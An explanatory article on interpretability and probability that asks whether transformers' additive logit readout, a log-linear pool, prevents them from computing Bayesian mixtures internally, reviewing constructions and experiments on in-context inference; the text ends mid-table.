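# Whether transformers compute Bayesian mixtures internally despite an additive logit readout

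## What are a Bayesian mixture and an additive logit readout?

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a text. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of the whole text is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that build up a vector at each token position over many layers and convert the last layer's vector into the prediction.

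When several processes could have produced the text so far, a Bayesian predictor averages their predictions, giving more weight to the processes that have explained the text well. A transformer's last step instead adds up scores, which has the same effect as multiplying probabilities. The earlier layers might still compute the Bayesian average and pass on the result, but the form of the last step does not settle whether they do.

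### The Bayesian mixture

A hypothesis is a candidate process that could have produced the context and that assigns probabilities to the next token. Each hypothesis h starts with a prior probability P(h). Its likelihood is the probability it gives to the tokens that have in fact appeared. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, breaks the likelihood down into one factor per token. With $x_{1:t}$ for the first t tokens and ∝ for "equal up to the rescaling", Bayes' rule then reads

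$$P(h \mid x_{1:t}) \propto P(h)\; P(x_1 \mid h)\; P(x_2 \mid h, x_1) \cdots P(x_t \mid h, x_{1:t-1}).$$

This is the posterior: the probabilities of the hypotheses after the context has had its say. The prediction for the next token is then

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) = \sum_h P(h \mid x_{1:t})\, P(x_{t+1} \mid h, x_{1:t}),$$

an average of the hypotheses' own predictions with the posterior as weights. That average is the Bayesian mixture, also known as the posterior predictive distribution.

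Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained small transformers on several artificial sources. The simplest is a coin that lands on 1 with probability either 0.2 or 0.8, each equally likely beforehand. Each 1 multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each 0 divides them by four. After a single 1, the posterior probability is 0.8 that the bias is 0.8 and 0.2 that it is 0.2, so the mixture predicts another 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After two 1s, the odds are 16 to 1 and the prediction is about 0.76. If the bias could be any number between 0 and 1, the calculation would be the same with an integral in place of the sum.

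Training gives good reason to expect a network's output to come close to the mixture. It lowers the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. Suppose a hypothesis is drawn from the prior and the sequence is then drawn from that hypothesis. The expected loss of any predictor then equals the loss of the mixture plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, which is zero only when they coincide, so the mixture is the unique optimum. This argument concerns only outputs, and Feder and Urbanke themselves caution that agreement in loss does not show that the network computes a posterior.

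Some hypotheses concern a situation that changes as the text goes on. A hidden Markov model is a process that emits tokens as it moves between unseen states, so even an observer who knows the model has to infer which state the process is in. The posterior over those states is called the belief state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a three-state process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees a 1 should assign probability 2/3 to having seen the fixed 1 and 1/3 to having seen a random bit that happened to be 1. The next token is a random bit if the observer saw the fixed 1, and a 0 otherwise, so the probability that it is a 1 is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. To update the belief state, the observer multiplies it by a matrix specific to the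 observed token, then rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1. This is Bayes' rule with an extra step that accounts for the process moving between states.

### The additive logit readout

The standard description of a transformer's internals comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding (a learned vector for that vocabulary item). Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it. A component can't overwrite an earlier contribution, but it can cancel one by adding its negative.

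A layer consists of an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network). The attention part has several heads. Each head compares the current position with itself and the earlier ones, turns the comparison scores into weights that sum to one, and brings over a weighted average of information from those positions. The MLP works on one position at a time. It applies a linear map, then a nonlinear function to each number separately, then another linear map. After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the vector, and a matrix called the unembedding turns it into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. The softmax converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

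Since the final stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the logits are a sum too. Write the final stream as $e + \sum_i a_i + \sum_l m_l$, with e the embedding, $a_i$ the heads' outputs and $m_l$ the MLPs' outputs. The logit of token y is

$$\text{logit}(y) = \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(w_y \cdot e + \sum_i w_y \cdot a_i + \sum_l w_y \cdot m_l\Big),$$

where $w_y$ is the unembedding vector for y, with the normalisation's learned gains folded in, and ρ is the root mean square of the final stream's entries. Older models use a normalisation that also subtracts the mean, but as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain, that version is likewise a linear map plus a constant once its scale counts as fixed. This final normalisation and linear map together are the additive logit readout.

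The condition on ρ matters somewhat because ρ depends on the whole stream, so removing one head changes ρ and with it the share of every other component. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), which traces predictions back to individual features of the readout, follows the usual practice of holding ρ fixed at its value in the run under study. For a given run, the contributions then add up closely in real models. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) gave models a list of sentences with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" and split the difference between the two labels' logits into contributions. The sum of the contributions matched the model's actual logit difference with a mean error of 0.045 nats (units of natural logarithm) in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B.

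Such a split shows which components wrote last. In Qwen3-4B the correct label led by 0.68 nats on average, and attention heads in the last six of the 36 layers contributed 0.66 of that. But when Gao and Gao moved activations between matched prompts, they found that heads in earlier layers had collected the label information. A quarter to a third of what those heads wrote reached the logits through the late attention heads, about forty percent through the late MLPs, and the rest directly. The additive readout sums contributions that depend on attention weights and nonlinear functions in successive layers.

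### Two ways of pooling predictions

Statisticians have long studied how to merge several probability distributions into one. The linear pool is a weighted arithmetic average of the probabilities, and a Bayesian mixture is a linear pool whose weights are the posterior. The log-linear pool, or logarithmic pool, takes a weighted sum of the log-probabilities, exponentiates it and renormalises:

$$p(y) \propto \prod_i p_i(y)^{\lambda_i}.$$

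An additive logit readout behaves like a geometric mean. For example, the 2022 paper *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* pools forecasts of 0.001 and 0.5 at equal weights and gets about 0.03, whereas the arithmetic average would be 0.25. If the weights need not sum to one, the result is a product of experts, which Hinton (1999) proposed in *Products of Experts* for data that must satisfy many constraints at once. Each expert covers one constraint, and a low probability from any of them is enough to rule out an outcome.

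Summed logits belong to the second family. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the softmax of the total equals the renormalised product of the distributions that each contribution would give on its own. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) gives an example using a one-layer toy model with the input "The quick brown". One head adds 1.5 to the logit of "fox" and another adds 0.6 to that of "dog". With the embedding and the MLP included, the output is 31.6 percent "fox" and 14.5 percent "dog". The factors in this product depend on how the analyst divides the network into components, and they are not necessarily forecasts that the network computes anywhere. Merging two heads into one component changes the set of factors but not the output.

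How much the choice of pool matters depends on how far the hypotheses disagree. Suppose hypothesis A has posterior 0.9 and gives a certain token probability 0.001, while hypothesis B has posterior 0.1 and gives the same token 0.9. The mixture is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0909,

about 9.1 percent, nearly all of it due to B. For the log-linear pool with the same weights, treat "this token" and "any other token" as the two possible outcomes and average the log-odds. A's log-odds are ln(0.001/0.999) = −6.91 and B's are ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, so the average is 0.9 × (−6.91) + 0.1 × 2.20 = −6.00. Converted back, that is a probability of about 0.25 percent, smaller than the mixture by a factor of 37. (With a full vocabulary the figure stays at 0.25 percent if A and B divide the remaining probability among the other tokens in the same proportions, and rises if they do not.)

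If the posterior is right, the log-linear answer has an expected log loss of 0.79 bits on this one prediction, against 0.44 for the mixture. For the coin, the two rules nearly agree. After a single 1, the mixture gives a probability of 0.68 and the log-linear pool gives 0.70. An experiment can distinguish the two rules only where an unlikely hypothesis strongly favours a token that the likely ones consider almost impossible.

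Bayesian inference also involves adding logarithms. Suppose the token in the example does appear. B gave it 900 times the probability that A did, so the odds of B against A rise from 1 to 9 to 100 to 1. In logarithms, −2.20 + 6.80 = 4.61. The likelihood ratios from independent pieces of evidence multiply, so their logarithms add, and a softmax over each hypothesis's log-prior plus its accumulated log-likelihood returns exactly the posterior. Bayesian prediction uses multiplication to find the hypotheses' weights and then averages their predictions with those weights. The problem with the readout is that its softmax runs over tokens, not hypotheses. Adding logits there is right when the components bring independent evidence about the next token, such as one about grammar and another about topic, but wrong when they represent rival accounts of the text, only one of which can be true.

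According to *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015), a log-linear pool whose weights sum to one gives the same result whether each expert updates on a shared piece of evidence before pooling or the pool updates afterwards. A linear pool with fixed weights lacks this consistency with Bayesian updating. The Bayesian mixture has it because its weights change with the evidence, so a network that imitated the mixture would have to recompute the weights at every token.

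Some architectures average after the softmax. *Thoughtbubbles* (2025) describes a transformer in which one token can occupy several parallel residual streams. The model decodes each stream into a probability distribution and takes a weighted average of the distributions, which is a linear pool. This takes a lot of computation when the vocabulary is large, so the largest version, with 1.9 billion parameters, averages the streams first and applies a single softmax. The result is a log-linear pool, apart from any effect of the final normalisation. An ordinary transformer has one stream per position and one softmax at the end. To output a mixture, it must represent the logarithms of the averaged probabilities before the readout, in a form that the readout can convert into logits.

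In a mixture, a hypothesis with a small posterior can still make a token fairly likely even if the token is nearly impossible under every other hypothesis. In a log-linear pool, the other hypotheses can largely suppress that token's probability. Safety researchers care which pool a network uses because some arguments about malign hypotheses inside learned predictors rely on the mixture's behavior.

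### Inference in the forward pass and inference by training

"Transformers are Bayesian" can mean two things. The meaning discussed here concerns a single forward pass, in which the model computes a prediction from a context with its weights fixed. The hypotheses are processes that might have produced the context, and any posterior over them must be in the activations. This meaning is closely related to in-context learning, a model's ability to adapt to a task from the text in its context without changing its weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this amortised Bayesian inference, meaning that training has produced a map from contexts to approximately Bayesian predictions, which the network uses without explicitly running Bayes' rule over a written-down prior.

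The other meaning concerns training. Here the hypotheses are settings of the weights, or the functions or programs that those weights implement, and the evidence is the whole training set. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss. For functions that fit a training set, Mingard (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the probability that SGD ends up at the function with the probability that randomly drawn weights would express it, given that they fit the data. The second probability largely determined the first, with smaller differences that depended on settings such as batch size. The match is not exact in theory either. If training were perfectly Bayesian, the chance of arriving at particular weights would depend only on the prior and the loss. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network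 at Random* (2025) gives two reasons why SGD falls short of that. It would need unrealistically long to explore the space of weights, and on small scales its distribution over weights is not the Bayesian one.

Neither of these two claims implies the other. A training method that isn't at all Bayesian could still produce a network that computes a Bayesian mixture over its context. Sampling weights exactly from a Bayesian posterior could also return a network that computes no such mixture, if networks of that kind fit the data well enough. Nor does a posterior over weights mean that predictions are averaged over weights at run time, because training normally produces a single network.

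*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) combines both levels of inference in one model. In one of its settings, each context is a series of draws from an urn, and the network sees a fixed collection of urns in training. One strategy is a Bayesian mixture over exactly those urns, and the other is a mixture over all the urns that could have been in the collection. Both strategies infer an urn from the context, which is inference of the first kind. During training, the balance between them shifts according to how well each fits the data and how complex it is, and Wurgaft and colleagues treat this balance as a posterior too. Their model predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, but because it did so without access to the weights, it leaves open what the activations contain.

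## Can a network with an additive readout output a Bayesian mixture?

The additive readout constrains only the last step of the computation. Suppose that the logit of every token y is the logarithm of its mixture probability plus a constant:

$$\text{logit}(y) = \log \sum_h P(h \mid x_{1:t})\, P(y \mid h, x_{1:t}) + c.$$

The output is exactly the Bayesian mixture if each token's logit is the log of its mixture probability plus a constant c. The softmax's exponential undoes the logarithm, and its normalization removes c, which may vary with the context but not with the token. No other logits produce the mixture, because two sets of logits give the same probabilities only if they differ by a constant.

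The question is therefore whether the earlier layers can put the logarithm of a weighted sum into the residual stream. That logarithm does not split into one term per hypothesis. How much hypothesis B adds to a token's logit depends on how likely the token already is under hypothesis A. (The final vector is also much narrower than the vocabulary, 768 numbers for 50,257 tokens in the smallest GPT-2 model, so some output distributions are out of reach whatever the layers compute.)

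### Four steps to the mixture

A network could compute the required logits in four steps:

1. For each hypothesis, add up the log-probabilities it gave to the tokens so far, plus its log-prior.
2. Turn these totals into posterior weights.
3. Average the hypotheses' next-token probabilities with those weights.
4. Take the logarithm.

*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) presents a three-layer transformer, constructed by hand, that performs close relatives of the first three. In the paper's task, each token depends on one of the last m tokens. The process picks how far back to look (the lag) at random, with probabilities that are fixed within a sequence but differ between sequences. It then draws the new token from a fixed table, using the row for the token at that lag.

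The first layer gives each lag an attention score equal to the log-probability of the current token under that lag. The softmax turns these scores into the probability that each lag produced the token, assuming all lags were equally likely beforehand. The second layer averages these probabilities over the context. The third multiplies the averages by a learned factor and applies a softmax to get a weight for each lag, then uses these weights to average the tokens at those lags. The output matrix, which holds the table, converts this average into a prediction. Because the matrix is linear, the prediction equals the weighted average of the lags' own predictions.

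The first step is difficult because attention weights sum to one, so attention returns averages instead of sums. For the coin with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, the average log-likelihood ratio per toss is ln 4 after either a single 1 or ten 1s in a row, but the odds should be 4 to 1 in the first case and about a million to 1 in the second. The network therefore has to get the number of tosses from its positional information and multiply the average by it.

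In D'Angelo and Flammarion's construction, the division does little harm because the weights come from one step of an optimisation method whose stable step size is inversely proportional to the sequence length. These weights match the Bayes-optimal ones to first order when the evidence is weak, but diverge from them in longer sequences. *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (2023) includes the scaling explicitly. In its setting, several linear rules are candidate explanations for a list of numerical examples. The network computes each rule's error on every example, sums the squared errors with a scaled aggregation step, divides by minus twice the noise variance and applies a softmax. For Gaussian noise and equal priors, the result is exactly the posterior over the rules.

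For the second step, attention already has a softmax, but it runs over positions. D'Angelo and Flammarion can use it directly because each of their hypotheses corresponds to a position. When hypotheses are not positions, the network needs some other way to normalise, such as MLPs that approximate the exponentials and the division. (A later section looks at how trained networks do it.)

Attention is well suited to the third step because it multiplies vectors by weights and adds up the results. But as Chedid points out, predicting from an average can give a different result from averaging predictions. If two equally likely vectors are −1 and 1 and the later layers square their input, averaging first gives 0, while squaring first gives an average of 1. The order makes no difference if the vectors already hold next-token probabilities and nothing nonlinear follows.

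An MLP can approximate the remaining step, the logarithm. *Transformers as Unsupervised Learning Algorithms* (2025) uses a two-layer MLP for this in a construction for fitting Gaussian mixtures. The approximation works only over a finite range, because the logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. For probabilities between one in a million and one, a piecewise-linear curve needs about 50 segments to stay within 0.01 nats, or about one percent of the probability. D'Angelo and Flammarion's hand-built network outputs the averaged probabilities directly. If it ended in a softmax, it would need another component to take the logarithm, such as an MLP after the last attention layer.

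A network can also reach the right output without going through these steps. For the coin, the mixture depends only on the number of 1s minus the number of 0s in the context. An MLP could map that difference directly to the correct log-odds, which level off at ±1.39, without representing either bias. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (2026) proves a more general result of this kind. Attention layers compute moments of the data, such as averages, and an MLP converts them into logits for bins that divide the range of possible outcomes.

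The theorem bounds the distance between the output and the true posterior predictive distribution by a sum of four errors. One shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. The others come from the MLP's approximation, the width of the bins and the tails of the distribution. As with the logarithm, the guarantee for the MLP holds only on a bounded set of inputs. The theorem also establishes only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them.

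### Averaging log-probabilities

There is a shortcut that needs no nonlinear layer after the averaging. Suppose the vectors that attention averages hold each hypothesis's log-probabilities instead of its probabilities. The readout can then pass the average straight to the softmax:

$$\text{logit}(y) = \sum_h P(h \mid x_{1:t}) \log P(y \mid h, x_{1:t}).$$

This is a log-linear pool with the posterior as weights. A network that combined predictions this way could have an exact posterior in its activations and still make the wrong prediction. Finding a posterior in the residual stream therefore doesn't show that the network outputs a mixture.

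In the earlier example, hypothesis A has posterior 0.9 and gives a token probability 0.001, while hypothesis B has posterior 0.1 and gives it probability 0.9. The token's log-odds are −2.30 under the mixture and −6.00 under the shortcut. Nonlinear layers must supply the difference of 3.69 nats.

That correction can take little computation. For each token, each hypothesis's log-posterior is added to the log-probability it gives the token. The mixture's logit is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of these totals, which is a smooth version of their maximum. Using the maximum instead causes an error of at most the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. For the token in the example, the totals are −7.01 for A and −2.41 for B, so the maximum is −2.41, while the exact value is −2.40. Using the maximum for "any other token" as well gives log-odds of −2.30, which matches the mixture's to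 two decimals.

A network needs only one neuron that outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise to take the maximum of two numbers, since max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a). Storage is more of a difficulty, because the network has to keep the hypotheses' totals separate until this point. Once it has averaged the log-probabilities, it can't determine the correction from the average alone.

### How far apart the two pools are

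The size of the correction depends on how much the hypotheses disagree. Write $w_h$ for the posterior of hypothesis h, $\ell_h$ for the log-probability it gives to token y, and μ for the posterior average of the $\ell_h$. Then

$$\sum_h w_h e^{\ell_h} = e^{\mu} \sum_h w_h e^{\ell_h - \mu} = e^{\mu}\Big(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(\ell) + \cdots\Big).$$

The first-order term vanishes because deviations from an average cancel. Taking logarithms gives

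$$\log \sum_h w_h e^{\ell_h} = \sum_h w_h \ell_h + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(\ell) + \cdots,$$

where the next term is a sixth of the third central moment. The log of the average equals the average of the logs plus half the posterior variance of the log-probabilities, plus higher terms. The mixture thus raises the logits of tokens that the hypotheses disagree about, compared with the log-linear pool.

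The softmax removes any shift common to all tokens, so only differences between tokens affect the output. This is why the two pools nearly agree for the coin. After a single 1, the log-probabilities of another 1 and of a 0 have the same posterior variance, 0.31, so the variance terms cancel. The remaining gap comes from the higher terms, with log-odds of 0.75 for the mixture and 0.83 for the log-linear pool.

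The variance formula works only for moderate disagreement. In the example with A and B, half the variance is 2.08 nats for the token in question, but the true difference between the log of the average and the average of the logs is 3.83. Adding more terms does not help, because with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 the series diverges once the two log-probabilities are more than about 3.8 nats apart, and here they differ by 6.8.

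It is easier to compute such cases directly. The table keeps the predictions of A and B as they are and varies the posterior of B:

| Posterior of B | Mixture | Log-linear pool | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 8.7% | 5.2 |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 0.25% | 37 |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.11% | 9.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.19% | 0.10% | 1.9 |

B matters to the mixture until its posterior falls to around 0.001, where it contributes about as much to the token's probability as A does. In the log-linear pool, B has lost nearly all of its influence by the time its posterior falls to 0.01.

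To tell the two pools apart, an experiment needs contexts in which the posterior is still divided between hypotheses, and tokens whose probabilities differ between those hypotheses by a factor of ten or more. Long contexts are often unsuitable because the posterior has concentrated on one hypothesis, so both pools give that hypothesis's prediction. Comparing probabilities on chosen tokens is far more informative than comparing average loss over a whole dataset, because the difference in loss can be very small. Using the log-linear pool adds 0.35 bits to the loss in the example with A and B, but less than 0.001 bits for the coin after a single 1, a difference that a small network's approximation error could easily hide.

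### Contributions that add in trained models

Trained language models seem to build some of their predictions by adding up partial answers. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied how the open model Pythia-2.8b completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They used direct logit attribution, which splits the logits into contributions from each component while holding the normalisation scale fixed.

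Some attention heads read from the subject, the Colosseum, and raised the logits of things associated with it, such as Italy and Rome. Others read from the words "country of" and raised the logits of many countries, whatever the subject was. Mixed heads did both, and the MLPs raised many countries without favouring the right one. Most of these components could not have produced the answer alone, but all of them raised the logit of "Italy". The heads that read from the subject raised the logits of associated things even when these were irrelevant. For example, one still promoted "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".

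This looks much like a product of experts, which is the right choice for this task because the answer must be a country and must be related to the Colosseum, and each requirement can rule out candidates independently. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (Coppola, 2026) applies the addition of independent evidence to claims that are either true or false. If a claim starts at even odds and each of two independent pieces of evidence would alone make it 80 percent likely, both together raise the odds to 16 to 1, or 94 percent. But if two rival hypotheses each give a token a probability of 80 percent, their mixture also gives it 80 percent, whatever their posterior weights. Factual recall of this sort doesn't involve rival accounts of the text, so the additive pattern that Chughtai and colleagues found isn't evidence against mixtures elsewhere.

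Coppola also proves that every transformer with sigmoid activations performs a form of belief propagation, an algorithm that passes probabilities between related claims. The theorem holds for any weights, including random ones, so it can't show that training leads a language model to average competing predictions.

Research on neurons that adjust a model's confidence is more relevant to this question. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons in the last layer of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that shift each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency in the training text. The model's output tends to be closer to those overall frequencies when it is uncertain.

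A Bayesian predictor that was unsure whether the context was informative would average its contextual prediction with the token frequencies. Adding a multiple of the log-frequency to the logits instead multiplies each probability by a power of the frequency, which is log-linear pooling. Only the final normalisation comes between these neurons and the logits, so no later layer can convert the result into an arithmetic average. Earlier layers could still have computed a mixture, which the neurons then adjust.

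### Additive does not mean independent

The logits of any network with this readout can be written as a sum of contributions, even if the network outputs an exact Bayesian mixture. If attention leaves log-odds of −6.00 in the residual stream and the last MLP adds 3.69, direct logit attribution would list two contributions that sum to about −2.3. The MLP's contribution depends on the posterior and on both hypotheses' predictions, so it is not an expert's forecast for this token.

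Stolfo and colleagues describe a neuron that corrects a bias in the rest of the network but could easily be mistaken for an independent expert that predicts rare tokens. Its direct effect is to promote rare tokens and suppress common ones. The model otherwise predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants, so when the neuron is more active, the output moves closer to the overall token frequencies.

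The same study describes "entropy neurons", whose effect direct logit attribution almost entirely misses. These neurons write to directions of the residual stream that the unembedding maps to almost zero. This increases the stream's norm, so the final normalisation divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink together. The prediction becomes less confident, usually without changing the top token. Stolfo and colleagues found such neurons in several model families, including a 7-billion-parameter model.

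They also found that induction heads drive one entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small. When a passage repeats, these attention heads find the earlier occurrence and promote the token that came next. Disabling three of them returned the neuron's activity nearly to its level on text without repetition. Holding the neuron at its usual level reduced the entropy of the output by up to 70 percent. So the induction heads raise the logit of a particular token and, through this neuron, also rescale every component's contribution.

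Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how much this scale undermines attribution. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, they compared the head's attributed contribution to the correct token's logit with how much that logit changed when they subtracted the head's output and recalculated the scale. On average, the two differed by 49 percent of the size of the actual change. This is compatible with the close match Gao and Gao found between summed contributions and logits, because their comparison was within a single run with the scale held fixed.

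Baroni and colleagues then replaced all the normalisation layers with fixed linear maps while fine-tuning the models. The discrepancy fell to zero, and the loss on a filtered test set rose by only 0.03 to 0.1 nats per token. GPT-2 models can therefore predict nearly as well with a strictly linear readout, and any mixture they compute must come mostly from attention and the MLPs.

Removing normalisation did cause problems that do not show up in the average loss. The entropy neurons stopped working, and the models became overconfident. The average entropy of GPT-2 Medium's output fell from 2.86 to 2.53. A linear method for estimating how changes in earlier activations affect the output was no more accurate without normalisation, which suggests that the method's errors come from other nonlinear parts of the network.

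To show that components act as independent experts, researchers need to change one and check that the others stay the same. Chughtai and colleagues ran this kind of test on the heads that promote countries or sports regardless of the subject. Patching different activations into the main heads did not reduce performance on average, so these heads seem to ignore the subject, though preliminary results suggested that this was less true in larger models. Attention in the heads that read from the subject sometimes depended on which relation the prompt asked about, so even in this task the independence was only partial.

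### Mixing before or after the softmax

*Thoughtbubbles*, the design with parallel residual streams, is one of the few architectures that make the choice of pool explicit. Its smaller models average the streams' output distributions, while its largest model averages the streams themselves before a single softmax. In both cases, the weights come from scores between 0 and 1, which the network updates at every layer where a stream can fork into copies.

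Suppose two streams held the predictions of hypotheses A and B, with scores in the ratio 9 to 1. Averaging their distributions with those weights would give the token a probability of 9.1 percent. Averaging the streams themselves would give it 0.25 percent, if the normalisation scale stayed fixed. That is 3.69 nats lower in log-odds, and there is no later layer to correct the difference.

The largest model could avoid this result, since its streams can exchange information before the end. In a 772-million-parameter version, a token's original stream attended to its own forks more than ten times as strongly as to other tokens. It could therefore combine the alternatives in its MLPs, well before the final average. An ablation with a 150-million-parameter model suggests that much of the benefit reaches the original stream. Validation loss was 3.21 using only that stream for the output, compared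 with 3.17 when averaging over all the streams and 3.27 for an ordinary transformer trained on twice as much text.

The network learns the streams and their scores only from the next-token loss, so the streams need not correspond to hypotheses, nor the scores to a posterior. The paper presents averaging the streams as a low-compute approximation to averaging the distributions, but it does not compare the two rules in the same model, so the approximation's effect on prediction quality remains unknown.

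## Do trained transformers predict as a Bayesian mixture would?

On artificial data with a known prior, transformers trained on next-token prediction come very close to the Bayesian mixture, and larger networks with more training come closer. But most of the evidence is average losses, and a log-linear pool often has nearly the same average loss as the mixture, so matching the mixture's loss doesn't rule out a log-linear pool.

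### Why training favours the mixture

On sequences drawn from the training prior, a network's expected log loss exceeds the mixture's by exactly its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the mixture, averaged over contexts. Researchers can therefore measure this average divergence by comparing the two losses, without looking inside the network.

A real network can miss the optimum because its architecture can't represent any function close enough to the mixture, or because training stops before finding one. Even if a network comes within 0.01 bits per token of the optimum, Pinsker's inequality allows its probability for a chosen outcome to be off by almost 6 percentage points on average, and by much more in rare contexts.

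Many regression experiments instead train the model to output a single number, using squared error as the loss. The optimal output is then the posterior mean, which is the average of the hypotheses' predicted values weighted by their posterior probabilities.

### Averaging or selecting

Xie and colleagues (2022) proposed that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. They modelled the training text as a mixture of hidden Markov models and showed that the prediction error approaches the Bayesian optimum as the number of examples in the prompt goes to infinity. Müller and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on datasets sampled from a chosen prior. Given a new dataset, these networks could return an approximate posterior predictive distribution in one forward pass. Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) used random sources in which the next symbol depends on a variable number of earlier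 ones. According to Feder and Urbanke, transformers and recurrent networks both reached the loss of context-tree weighting, an algorithm that averages over such sources.

The network may instead first identify the task and then apply the method for that task. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) develops this idea with a transformer that runs several statistical procedures and selects among them. The paper also shows why exact averaging could be difficult. For linear regression with an unknown noise level, the mixture's weights involve the determinant of a matrix that depends on all the inputs in the prompt, and a transformer that imitates the Bayesian predictor directly has to approximate those weights.

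Selecting and averaging give different predictions when the prompt is short. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, trained a 12-layer transformer on noise-free linear regression with ten inputs. The first weight was 3 in half the prompts and −3 in the other half. The other nine weights always came from the same normal distribution. While the evidence is evenly split, averaging puts the first weight at 0, which adds 9x₁² to the squared error, where x₁ is the first input. Picking one of the two values adds nothing half the time and 36x₁² the other half, or 18x₁² on average.

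The transformer's error almost exactly matched the error from averaging at every prompt length. Panwar and colleagues also worked out the network's implicit weights by collecting its predictions on 20 new inputs and solving the resulting equations. The weights were nearly identical to the mixture's posterior mean, and the researchers concluded that the network does not need a separate step to recognise the task.

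### Regression with two and three families

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split a network's squared error into the distance between its predictions and the posterior mean, and the uncertainty that remains for any predictor. They measured that distance for a 12-layer network with the GPT-2 architecture. The prompts came from two families of functions with five inputs, one linear and one that applied tanh to each input before weighting it. The weights were scattered around 3 in the linear family and around −3 in the tanh family, so the two families gave very different predictions.

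After training on 12.8 million prompts, the network's average squared distance from the mixture's prediction was below 0.01, the variance of the noise in the data. After three or four examples, the network's error was close to that of an oracle told which family was in use. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that, under certain conditions, the posterior probability of the wrong families falls exponentially as the number of examples grows.

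The match was looser in a harder test with a third family, which used signed squares of the inputs. At the lowest noise level, the mean squared errors were as follows:

| Examples in the prompt | Transformer | Mixture | Oracle told the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.15 | 18.03 | 4.06 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 1.74 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 0.156 | 0.109 | 0.013 |

After one example, the network's error was only 6 percent above the mixture's and far above the oracle's, as it would be if the network shared the mixture's uncertainty. After five examples, the network's error was 43 percent above the mixture's. The mixture's error was still eight times the oracle's, although the wrong families had an average posterior probability of only 0.001, presumably because a wrong family kept some weight and predicted badly on a few prompts.

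### Sequences with an exact reference

Regression networks of this kind output one number, so they reveal little about how a network combines probabilities over tokens. Feder and Urbanke trained ordinary next-token predictors with a softmax output and compared them with a reference they call informed Bayes, which is given the family of sources and the prior but not each sequence's parameters. Those parameters are new for every sequence, so a network can learn only the family and the prior from training.

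In the simplest case, the sources are coins. One two-layer network was trained on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with biases drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The first should predict better on test coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8 because its prior is narrower. Its total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second network's, and the difference between the two corresponding Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits, each with a standard error of 0.015 bits.

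The other sources are Markov chains, in which the probabilities of the next token depend only on the current one. They differ in what a predictor can learn from one part of a sequence about another:

- In the product source, each of the 64 tokens stands for a pair of values from 1 to 8, and each value follows its own chain. A fixed table, the encoding, assigns the pairs to tokens.
- The hidden-encoding source has 16 tokens for pairs of a value from 1 to 2 and a value from 1 to 8, with a new random encoding for every sequence.
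- In the uniform-base source, the 64 rows of next-token probabilities share only a "depth", which controls how strongly each row concentrates on a few tokens.
- The shared-base source adds an unknown preference for certain tokens, which affects every row.

The two values in the product source change independently, so the probability of a pair is the product of two probabilities. Its logarithm is a sum, which suits an additive readout. But each of the two probabilities is a mixture over the possible chains for that value. When the encoding is also unknown, the correct prediction is an average over 259,459,200 distinguishable encodings, each with its own product.

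The table gives the gaps to informed Bayes in bits per token. A slash separates two training runs.

| Source | Layers | Largest gap | Gap after 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, known encoding | 2 | 0.124 | 0.004–0.009 |
| Product, known encoding | 4 | 0.044 / 0.049 | 0.001–0.006 |
| Product, hidden encoding | 2 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.105 / 0.096 |
| Product, hidden encoding | 8 | 0.025 / 0.022 | 0.0024 / 0.0018 |
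| Uniform base | 2 | 0.087 | 0.024–0.068 |
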